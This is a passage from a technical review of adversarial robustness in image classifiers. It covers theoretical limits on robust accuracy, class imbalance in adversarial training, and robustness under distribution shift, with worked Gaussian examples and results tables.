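This is 83% for η = 2L. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d and L is 1, a budget of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100, but only 2% for d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with a 100-dimensional latent space to CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for any classifier, changes of at most 10% of the typical image norm are enough to alter the predicted class of a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.2% were enough for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% for an ordinary one. The theoretical limit is 50 to 500 times as large as the changes needed to fool these networks, although Fawzi and colleagues believe their estimate is loose.

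In the cube and generator theorems, an input counts as vulnerable even if the change alters its true class. When classes touch, as in the evenly filled cube, even a perfect classifier's output changes at the border between them. Many of the inputs that count as vulnerable are therefore close to a different class and have no adversarial example in the usual sense.

Recent work has not made these limits much more relevant to natural images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to networks with random weights, so it concerns a type of classifier more than a type of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, but probably not a complete explanation of adversarial examples in practice.

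### Data in small, separate regions

People recognize most photographs despite small changes, which suggests that natural images allow a robust classifier. Fawzi and colleagues accept that this limits their own theorem, because if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very large d cannot be a correct model of natural images. The evidence from human vision is imperfect, since in the study that predicted a plateau near 90%, people also misclassified some attacked CIFAR-10 images.

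Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a tiny fraction of the space. (They call such data "concentrated", which is a different property from concentration of measure.)

An input is safe from perturbations of size up to ε only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. Trimming 0.1 from the surface of a ball of radius 1 leaves 73% of its volume in three dimensions, but less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of it in 3,072 dimensions. If the region is such a ball, the classifier is robust only if most inputs of the class fall in that remainder.

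Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and few inputs of any class lie within 2ε of another class's region. Small volume alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could share the same volume.

Pal et al. give an example on the sphere, where one class lies within 0.1 of a pole and the other is spread evenly over the rest. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the second class is close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A classifier with its boundary 0.7 from the pole withstands changes of up to 0.5 on nearly every input. Shafahi's theorem does not rule this out, because the first class becomes infinitely dense at the pole. Pal's theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to learn one from examples.

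Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues also suggest that the arrangement of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST images by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to attack, but the best achievable robustness stayed the same after accounting for the increase in all distances. At 56 by 56 pixels, these digits have 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10 images, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to CIFAR-10's images being more varied and spread out.

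### Same pictures, different pixel values

Ding and colleagues changed how the data were distributed while leaving the pictures recognizable. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each colour value x towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and at p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1. Ding's group trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, so the networks never met an unfamiliar kind of image. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255:

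| Saturation level p | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Boundary error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 44.5 points |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 42.2 points |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 16.4 points |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0.5 points |
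| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3 points |

Between the original images and level 16, standard accuracy under ordinary training fell by only 2 points, while the adversarially trained network's boundary error almost disappeared. Blurring MNIST had the opposite effect on robustness. Standard accuracy under ordinary training stayed near 99%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on the most blurred ones.

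A likely explanation is that networks can learn to round colour values that are already close to 0 or 1, as in the model with binary features. A weak attack does not seem to account for the effect. Ding's group also trained a certifiable network on MNIST digits rounded to pure black and white, and proved that its robust error was at most 3.00%. The same method gave an upper bound of 37.70% on the original digits.

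Neither the limits on colour values nor the distance between classes explains why networks resist more attacks on saturated images. Saturated images leave the attacker less room, because colour values cannot go below 0 or above 1, but letting the attacker exceed those limits made almost no difference. Saturation also moves the classes farther apart. However, when Ding and colleagues shrank the black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of blurred digits, networks still resisted 98.5% of attacks, compared with 89.6% for the blurred digits.

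Ordinary choices in preparing images can have similar effects. Adjusting the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 images barely changed standard accuracy under ordinary training but changed robust accuracy considerably. A training method's robustness on one set of photographs may therefore poorly predict its robustness on another set with different exposure.

These experiments do not establish the limit on robust accuracy for either version of the data. Later networks reached 73.71% on unaltered CIFAR-10, compared with 43.2% in these experiments. On the CIFAR-10 versions, robust accuracy kept rising with more images up to the full training set, though on MNIST it had levelled off by 27,000 images.

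### Pairing images from different classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each picture by up to ε can turn both into the same image halfway between them. Any classifier then gets at least one of the two wrong.

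Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 images from each of two classes, listed every cat–horse pair that was close enough, and had a matching algorithm form as many pairs as possible without using an image twice. If it forms 200 pairs, every classifier makes at least 200 errors on the 4,000 images, a robust error of 5%. In general, if C is the share of each class left unpaired, then

$$\text{lowest possible robust error} = \tfrac12\,(1 - C)$$

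Some classifier reaches this value exactly. The same result holds for whole distributions, where C is an optimal transport cost, the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into another. The cost of moving a unit of probability is 0 between inputs within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise.

For Gaussian classes with independent noise, the best strategy for an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε is to erase every feature whose average is below ε and weaken the rest by ε. In the earlier example with one sturdy feature and 10,000 faint ones, this leaves only the sturdy feature, with its average reduced from 1 to 0.94. The lowest possible robust error is 17.4%. The classifier that achieves it has a boundary error of 1.5 points, because it ignores the faint features and makes most of its errors even without an attack. The distribution can therefore limit robustness mainly by lowering the standard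 accuracy of the most robust classifier.

On real images, the pairing limit on error is low at ordinary attack budgets. Bhagoji's group tested 3s and 7s from MNIST, two kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were too well separated for the limits to be of much interest. Under Euclidean attacks, adversarially trained networks did worse than the limit, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge beyond a budget of 1.5, even though it would take a much larger budget there than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

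At CIFAR-10's usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, two images can be paired only if they are within a distance of 1. Prach and Lampert's estimate implies that neighbours this close are extremely rare, so a sample of 4,000 probably contains almost no such pairs. The pairing method can therefore underestimate the limit for the full distribution. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes this problem and also calculates limits after spreading each image into a small Gaussian cloud, which stands in for similar images missing from the sample.

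The original method applies to two-class problems and measures loss by counting errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of lower bound to many classes and to other losses, such as cross-entropy.

### Measured concentration and the remaining boundary error

The pairing limit applies even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. Real classifiers make some, and concentration of measure could make many inputs vulnerable even when errors are few. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how far this happens with real images in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the most densely packed images with boxes and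 treated everything outside the boxes as the region of error.

On CIFAR-10 they found a region with 14.2% of the test images that grew to 29.2% when they added everything within 8/255. A classifier wrong exactly there would have a boundary error of 15 points. The network from Mądry's group had a similar standard error but a boundary error of about 40 points, so concentration could account for at most 15 of them. The same calculation for other cases gives:

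| Data set and budget | Classifier | Boundary error | Most that measured concentration could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Mądry's group | 9.5 points | 6.9 points |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.5 | Best available in 2019 | 19.0 points | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Mądry's group | 40.3 points | 15.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Top of RobustBench | 20.0 points | 12.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | Average of 20 robust models | 15.4 points | 0.7 points |

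The last column contains upper estimates, apart from sampling error, because a better search might find a region that grows less. For example, a classifier might be wrong only on the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 0.031. If average brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, the attacker can bring only another 3% of images into that region. Gilmer and colleagues found a similarly simple region in MNIST that held 1% of the images. Its average distance from a random image was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network's errors.

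Later estimates attribute less of the vulnerability to the data distribution. Xiong and colleagues describe a method that found higher achievable robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit on robustness must also take the labels into account. Estimates based on concentration alone allow errors to lie anywhere, including where no trained classifier would make them, so the true limit for trained classifiers could be higher.

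For adversarially trained networks like Mądry's, these limits explain at most about a third of the boundary error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and probably much less. The share is less certain for the best current network, because excluding images that no longer fit their labels could lower its boundary error to as little as 13.7 points, close to the 12.2 points in the table. Under the Euclidean budget, concentration explains almost none of the boundary error. The rest is avoidable in principle, but Mahloujifar and colleagues caution that learning a classifier with such well-placed errors may be very hard or even infeasible.

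## Class balance: why rare classes are easier to attack

The lowest robust error that a distribution allows is an average over all inputs, so it depends on how common each class is. Most real-world data sets are long-tailed, with many examples of a few head classes and few examples of many tail classes. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. A classifier trained on such data makes fewer errors overall if it assigns ambiguous inputs to the more common class. This moves its decision boundary towards the rare class, leaving more of that class's inputs close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

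### How far the boundary moves

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) calculates the effect of class imbalance for two Gaussian classes. Each input has n features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η in the common class and −η in the rare class. The common class has r times as many examples as the rare one. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε, which is less than η. All the features are equally informative, so the best classifier weights them equally, whether or not there is an attacker. Training therefore only affects where the boundary lies between the two class centres.

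With balanced classes the boundary lies halfway. The lowest overall standard error requires moving it a distance of ln r/(2√n η) towards the rare class. The lowest overall robust error requires moving it further, by ln r/(2√n(η − ε)), because the attacker pushes the two classes together and most inputs in the larger overlap belong to the common class. The rare class's robust error is then

$$R_{\text{rob}}^{\text{rare}}(\text{ordinary}) = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right)$$

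$$R_{\text{rob}}^{\text{rare}}(\text{adversarial}) = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Replacing the first term with −√n η gives the rare class's standard error in each case.

Suppose there are two features, η is 1 and ε is 0.5. The centre of the rare class is 1.41 from the halfway point, and an attacker can move an input 0.71 towards the boundary. At a ratio of 5 to 1, ordinary training leaves a distance of 0.85 between the boundary and the rare class's centre. Adversarial training leaves only 0.28, so an attacker can flip even a perfectly typical member of the rare class. Counted within each class, the errors are:

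| Class ratio and training | Rare class, standard error | Rare class, boundary error | Rare class, robust error | Common class, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, either kind | 7.9% | 16.1% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 to 1, ordinary | 19.9% | 24.6% | 44.5% | 10.1% |
| 5 to 1, adversarial | 39.1% | 27.6% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

Adversarial training still lowers the overall robust error, from 15.8% to 13.8%, because five-sixths of the inputs belong to the common class.

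The model leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, which is to stop a classifier from relying on fragile features. All the features in the model are alike, so none is more fragile than the others, and with balanced classes adversarial and ordinary training give the same classifier. On photographs, how the two kinds of training compare depends on the attack budget. Cho and colleagues trained networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The adversarially trained networks were more robust over all classes, but the ordinary ones were more robust on the tail classes, as the formulas predict. At 8/255 the ordinary network loses this advantage, since Wu and colleagues measured 0.00% robust accuracy for one trained on similar data.

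### Label shift

The proportions of the classes in use may differ from those in the training data while the inputs within each class stay the same. This is called label shift. It leaves each class's error rate unchanged and changes only the weights in the average, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two classifiers in the example:

| Position of the boundary | Robust error, 5 to 1 traffic | Robust error, half and half | Robust error, rare class only |
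|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training at 5 to 1 | 15.8% | 27.3% | 44.5% |
| After adversarial training at 5 to 1 | 13.8% | 35.0% | 66.7% |
| Halfway between the classes | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

The adversarially trained classifier has the lower robust error as long as the rare class makes up less than about 24% of deployment traffic. The rare class made up 17% of the training data, so a modest increase in its share is enough to make the adversarially trained classifier the worse choice.

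A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for them without retraining, by moving the boundary to match the new value of r. (Changes in the inputs themselves are harder to correct.) But the proportions in ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to which classes are attacked. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that an attacker can deliberately target the tail classes. If the rare class is the one worth attacking, as with malware among mostly harmless files, the last column of the table matters most. The halfway boundary is the safest choice when the attacker may pick either class, because moving it in either direction raises one class's error above 24%. It raises robust error on the original traffic by about 10 percentage points.

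### Long-tailed photographs

Researchers usually study imbalance with CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class is smaller than the previous one by a constant factor. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the largest class has 5,000 training images, the smallest has 100, and the whole set has about 14,000. The test set stays balanced, so every result on it reflects a label shift between training and testing.

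*Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sharper division, with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the other five. After ordinary training, average standard accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare ones. After adversarial training, it was about 16 times as high, and three of the five rare classes had 0% accuracy even without an attack. These three included frogs and trucks, which the ordinary network had classified correctly about 40% and 60% of the time.

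The errors also go in the direction the Gaussian model predicts. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) found that a network often misclassified attacked tail-class images from CIFAR-10-LT as head classes.

Cho and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Their tail class is the smallest one, trucks:

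| Training method | Robust accuracy, all classes | Standard accuracy, tail class | Robust accuracy, tail class | Attack success rate, tail class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 29.3% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| With a balanced loss | 35.9% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Balanced loss and a balanced teacher | 38.9% | 73.8% | 36.9% | 50% |

Attack success rate is a more useful measure here than overall robust accuracy or boundary error. The overall robust accuracy of 29.3% does not show that the attack nearly always succeeds on the tail class. Boundary error would also obscure this, as it did for the weak model on RobustBench. For the tail class, it is only 11.7 points under plain adversarial training and rises to 41.2 points with the balanced loss.

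For the method in the last row, Cho and colleagues first build a balanced training set by repeating tail-class images and leaving out some head-class ones, then adversarially train a "teacher" network on it. They train the final network on all the data, using the balanced loss and a penalty for differing from the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100-LT, the teacher had lower overall robust accuracy than networks trained on all the data with rebalancing methods, but it had higher robust accuracy on the tail classes and worked better as a teacher than those networks did.

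Robust overfitting does more damage to rare classes. When training with the balanced loss continued to the end, robust accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.4% over all classes but from 22.0% to 8.7% on trucks. The teacher almost prevented this drop in a small network, where accuracy on trucks ended at 36.2%. In a larger network, accuracy on trucks fell from 33.7% to 12.7% even with the teacher.

### Too uneven or too small

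A long-tailed data set has fewer images than the balanced one it came from, so its poor results could come from scarcity as well as imbalance. Wu and colleagues compared adversarial training on three versions of CIFAR-10: the full set, the long-tailed set, and a balanced set with as many images as the long-tailed one, about 1,400 per class. On the small balanced set, accuracy was lower in every class than on the full set. On the long-tailed set, accuracy declined from the head classes to the tail classes, and the head classes were more robust than under balanced training. The largest class has the same 5,000 images in the long-tailed and full sets, so its greater robustness can be explained by a decision boundary that has moved away from it, but not by extra data.

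This comparison does not settle how much of the tail's weakness comes from scarcity, since the smallest class had 100 images in one set and 1,400 in the other. Another of Wu's experiments helps because it moved the boundaries away from the rare classes without adding information about them. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and, without training it further, lowered each class's score by an amount proportional to the logarithm of its number of training images. Standard accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, so the network had already learned enough to recognize many of the rare images it had been getting wrong. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.2% to 30.5%.

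A similar correction during training gave almost the same result, with 74.5% standard accuracy and 30.6% robust accuracy. Boundary error therefore rose from 34.2 to 43.9 points. Most of the gain in standard accuracy came from images that the network now classifies correctly but that an attacker can still make it misclassify. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 reach about 50% robust accuracy in comparable tests, so much of the shortfall probably comes from having too few images, which correcting the boundary can't fix.

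A higher imbalance ratio makes both problems worse because it removes images and makes the classes less equal. Wu's networks trained with plain adversarial training had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 35.5% at a ratio of 10, 28.2% at 50 and 26.0% at 100.

### Reweighting and balanced softmax

The simplest remedies make examples from rare classes count for more in training, either by repeating them or by multiplying their loss. In Wu's tests, repeating them lowered standard accuracy to 58.6% and AutoAttack accuracy to 24.3%, probably because the network memorized the few images it saw so often.

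Multiplying the rare class's loss by ρ replaces ln r with ln(r/ρ) in the Gaussian formulas, so setting ρ to the imbalance ratio r moves the boundary back to the halfway point. In the two-feature example, this correction raises the common class's standard error by 5.5 points after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it raises the common class's robust error by almost 21 points, from 3.3% to 24.0%. The second increase is larger because the boundary moves further and the attacked classes overlap more.

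Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with 5,000 pictures of cats and 50 of horses. Under ordinary training, even a large weight on horses only slightly reduced accuracy on cats. Under adversarial training, raising the weight from 1 to 150 increased robust accuracy on horses from 0% to about 50% and lowered it on cats from 100% to about 50%. The average over the two classes stayed at 50%, the same as for a classifier that labels every picture "cat". Fifty horses were apparently too few for robust learning, and raising the weight only shifted errors from horses to cats. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict to poor separation between the classes in the network's internal features, and their method trains the network to separate them better.

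Balanced softmax builds the correction into the loss. If n_i is the number of training images in class i and z_i is the network's score for that class, the loss for an image of class y is

$$L = -\log \frac{n_y^{\tau}\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\, e^{z_i}}$$

The constant τ is usually 1. During training, more common classes get a larger head start, so the network has to give rare classes higher scores on their own images to overcome it. After training, the classifier compares the scores without the head start, as if all classes were equally common. If the deployment proportions are known and unequal, adding the logarithm of each class's expected share to its score adapts the classifier to them.

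Balanced softmax alone may provide most of the benefit of more elaborate methods. RoBal, which Wu's group developed, combines it with three other components. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, removed those three and measured 29.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29.54% for the full method. The simpler version took about half the time and memory.

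### More varied images and unequal budgets

Yue and colleagues also applied random combinations of rotations, colour changes and other transformations to the training images. This raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 31.8% to 34.2% in a small network and from 32.8% to 37.2% in a larger one. On balanced CIFAR-10, such augmentation barely improves robust accuracy beyond what early stopping achieves.

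The gain seems to come from the variety of transformations. Of the 14 in the small network's set, only contrast changes improved robust accuracy when used alone. Three of the others clearly reduced it, yet adding those three to the remaining 11 raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.2%. Augmentation may help here because the data set is small, regardless of class balance. Testing augmentation on a balanced set of 14,000 images would show whether imbalance matters.

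*Taming the Long Tail*, published in May 2026, takes a different approach and varies the training budget by class. Training against a larger budget pushes the boundary further from a class, so its method, RobustLT, gives rare classes larger budgets than common ones. If K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, the budget for class y is

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\text{average of } \sqrt{\log K}}\;\varepsilon$$

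Averaging over all training images keeps the mean perturbation budget at ε, and α sets how much the budgets differ between classes. With α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10-LT, the largest class would train with a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest with about 13/255.

The square root comes from a theorem about two Gaussian classes, in which the right pair of budgets puts the boundary exactly halfway between them. With 20 features, η = 1 and a class ratio of 5 to 1, budgets of 0.40 for the common class and 0.55 for the rare one put the boundary there. With only two features, the classes overlap too much for any pair of budgets to achieve this.

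RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero early in training. Adding RobustLT to balanced softmax with augmentation increased AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 34.6% to 37.5%. Adding it to plain adversarial training increased accuracy from 26.2% to 27.5%, so unequal budgets seem to work better alongside a balanced loss than in place of one.

According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, an earlier method, CFA, does the opposite of RobustLT and gives larger budgets to the classes that are already more robust. In their tests on CIFAR-10-LT, robust accuracy on the tail classes was 13.2% with plain adversarial training, 16.3% with CFA and 18.6% with RobustLT. Since both methods helped despite changing the budgets in opposite directions, it is unclear how much of either gain comes from the direction of the change.

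Zhao's own method, which reached 27.9%, adds a penalty for the pairs of classes that attacks most often make the classifier confuse, such as a tail class and the head class its images are mistaken for. The new penalty may account for only a small part of the improvement, because the method also corrects for class frequency and uses RobustLT's budgets, and RoBal reached 26.7% in the same comparison.

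### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

Rebalancing methods often change the size of a network's scores. This can weaken PGD without making the network more robust, as the rescaled final layer did in Wu's tests. RoBal's cosine classifier, which compares only the directions of the features and weights, has the same problem. When Yue and colleagues added it to balanced softmax, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 34.7% under PGD but fell from 29.5% to 28.4% under AutoAttack. They suggest that the classifier shrinks the gradients that PGD follows.

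The tail-class figures from Cho's experiments also come from PGD. Under PGD, RoBal had 33.1% robust accuracy on trucks, compared with 22.0% for balanced softmax alone. Under AutoAttack, however, RoBal's accuracy over all classes was lower than that of balanced softmax, at 28.8% compared with 32.3%. Cho's own method reached 34.3% under AutoAttack, so it still has an overall advantage, though a smaller one than under PGD. Its 15-point lead over balanced softmax on trucks may also be somewhat inflated.

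### Slight imbalance and standard accuracy

When deployed traffic has the same class balance as the training data, imbalance normally lowers a classifier's error on unattacked inputs, because the classifier can be right more often by favouring the common class. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) proved that the most robust classifier can be an exception. Under some conditions, its error on these inputs rises when the classes become slightly unequal and falls only when the imbalance becomes large.

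In the two-feature example this happens when ε is above 0.5. At a budget of 0.75, with traffic in the same proportions as the training data, the errors are:

| Class ratio | Standard error, ordinary classifier | Standard error, most robust classifier | Robust error, most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 36.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 7.3% | 11.6% | 30.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 5.8% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
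| 10 to 1 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

When the common class outnumbers the rare class 4 to 1, the most robust classifier's boundary lies past the centre of the rare class, and it misclassifies about 71% of that class without an attack. At 10 to 1, it almost always predicts the common class, so its boundary error is close to zero.

The theorem concerns standard error, while robust error in the example falls steadily as the imbalance grows. The result also requires a strong attacker, who at this budget can move inputs from each class three-quarters of the way to the halfway point between the classes. The danger for a developer is that overall robust error keeps falling while the classifier stops recognizing the rare class.

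### Class differences in balanced data

Classes can differ in robustness even when they have equal numbers of training examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training on balanced CIFAR-10 produces large differences between classes in both standard and robust accuracy, whereas ordinary training does not produce similar differences in standard accuracy. The classes that are already harder to classify lose the most accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports gaps between classes across data sets, network designs and training schedules. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure such gaps without running attacks, cites differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 points.

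A small change to the two-feature example shows how this can happen. Let the classes be equally common, but let one have twice the standard deviation of the other. The best straight boundary for each kind of training then gives these errors at a budget of 0.5:

| Training | Compact class, standard error | Spread-out class, standard error | Compact class, robust error | Spread-out class, robust error |
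|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.4% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| Adversarial | 2.9% | 31.9% | 11.8% | 45.4% |

Adversarial training lowers the average robust error by less than 2 points but widens the gap between the classes from 11 to 34 points. When an attacker pushes the classes together, the compact class has more inputs near the boundary, so moving the boundary away from that class prevents more errors than it causes.

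In Wu's experiments on balanced CIFAR-10, birds, cats and deer had the lowest robust accuracy. The network's internal features for cats were spread out and overlapped with those of other classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* likewise attributes part of the gap in robust accuracy between classes to some classes having similar features.

Some classes remain less robust than others even when they have more training images. In Yue's tests on CIFAR-10-LT, cats were the least robust class although they had more than ten times as many training images as trucks. A loss adjusted only for class size therefore does too little to improve robustness on cats. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) identifies weak classes by their average loss during training, which covers both rare classes and common but difficult ones.

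*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several remedies designed for balanced data. One adjusts each class's loss weight and margin according to its accuracy, another trains for the worst class, and a third shifts robustness between similar classes. Improving some classes this way can harm others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that adjusting class weights during training to narrow the gap between classes reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

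## When deployment traffic differs from the training data

Label shift changes only the proportions of the classes, but in deployment the inputs themselves often change too. A hospital may stain its tissue samples differently from those in the training data, or a road may be foggy when every training photograph was taken in sunshine. The classifier's decision boundary stays the same, but many more inputs can fall near it.

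### Sliding the bell curve

In the earlier worked example, the inputs' signed distances to the boundary follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. If a shift moves every input towards the boundary by the same amount, the figures become:

| Mean distance | Standard error | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training data) | 2.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
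| 1 | 15.9% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 19.1% | 38.3% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 9.2% | 57.9% |

A shift of one unit more than triples the boundary error. Under larger shifts, boundary error levels off and then falls because the classifier gets few inputs right even without an attack. The attack success rate keeps rising, so it better measures how fragile the remaining correct answers are.

Shifts that reduce standard accuracy by the same amount can produce different boundary errors. If the mean distance stays at 2 but the standard deviation doubles, standard error is again 15.9%, while boundary error is only 6.8%.

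### Towards the boundary, or beyond the training data

For a linear classifier with weights w, moving an input with label y by s changes its signed distance to the decision boundary by y⟨w, s⟩/‖w‖₂, so only the component of s along w affects that distance.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and training does little to determine where it lies in regions without examples. When deployment inputs shift into such a region, the network can still classify most of them correctly even though they lie much closer to the boundary. This happened in the blind-spot experiments on MNIST, where slightly reducing the images' contrast barely affected standard accuracy but made most attacks succeed.

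Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, proves a related result for a linear model whose training penalizes sensitivity to changes in chosen directions. If v holds the weights without a penalty, the matrix Σ′ describes the penalized directions and λ is the strength of the penalty, the weights become

$$w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v$$

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the penalty covers only the first direction. Increasing λ drives the first weight to zero, but the second stays at 0.8, so a deployment shift in the second direction moves the score as much as before. Rajput recommends penalizing all directions equally when a developer does not know how the inputs will change. But in the linear model, this divides both weights by the same number, which leaves the classifier's answers and margins unchanged. The theorem concerns how far scores and internal features move, and smaller movements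 don't necessarily mean fewer adversarial examples.

### Robust models on shifted images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured robust accuracy under shift for 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each data set they used four natural variants and 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The CIFAR-10 variants include two sets of new photographs from the original source, one of shrunken ImageNet pictures, and one of paintings, sketches and other renditions. The overall score weights the natural variants and the corruptions equally. Running AutoAttack 80 times per model would have taken too long, so they used a faster attack whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

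Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and 27 points on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the worst shifts were artistic renditions (38 points), changed contrast (32) and fog (30). Individual models show where the losses come from:

| Model | Test images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
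|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, most robust | Original | 93.2% | 70.7% | 22.5 points | 24% |
| | Shifted | 76.0% | 44.4% | 31.6 points | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, a weaker model | Original | 83.3% | 43.3% | 40.0 points | 48% |
| | Shifted | 64.9% | 25.3% | 39.6 points | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, most robust | Original | 95.5% | 85.0% | 10.6 points | 11% |
| | Shifted | 80.0% | 60.8% | 19.2 points | 24% |
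| ImageNet, ℓ∞, most robust | Original | 78.9% | 59.8% | 19.1 points | 24% |
| | Shifted | 45.8% | 23.6% | 22.3 points | 49% |

Robust accuracy falls by 36 points on ImageNet, and ordinary errors account for 33 of them. Boundary error rises by only 3 points, but the success rate doubles, as it does in the lower rows of the bell-curve table.

The bell curve describes these results fairly well. We can fit it to a model's standard and robust accuracies on the original images, then slide it until its standard accuracy matches the model's on the shifted images. In the table's order, this predicts robust accuracies of 40.5%, 22.6%, 57.1% and 25.5% on the shifted images, all within 4 points of the measured values. Averaged over many kinds of shift, the drop in accuracy therefore looks mostly like a general movement of inputs towards the boundary.

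### How well the original test predicts the shifted one

For most shifts, a linear fit using models' robust accuracy on the original images explains more than 90% of the variation in their robust accuracy on the shifted images. Standard accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images hardly predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones. A developer choosing a model for changing conditions therefore learns much more from testing robustness on familiar data than from measuring standard accuracy.

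The line's slope is less than one, so only part of any improvement on the original data carries over to shifted data. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the table lost 26 points, and the weaker one lost 18. For fog on ImageNet, 10 extra points of robust accuracy on the original images bring only about one extra point on the foggy ones.

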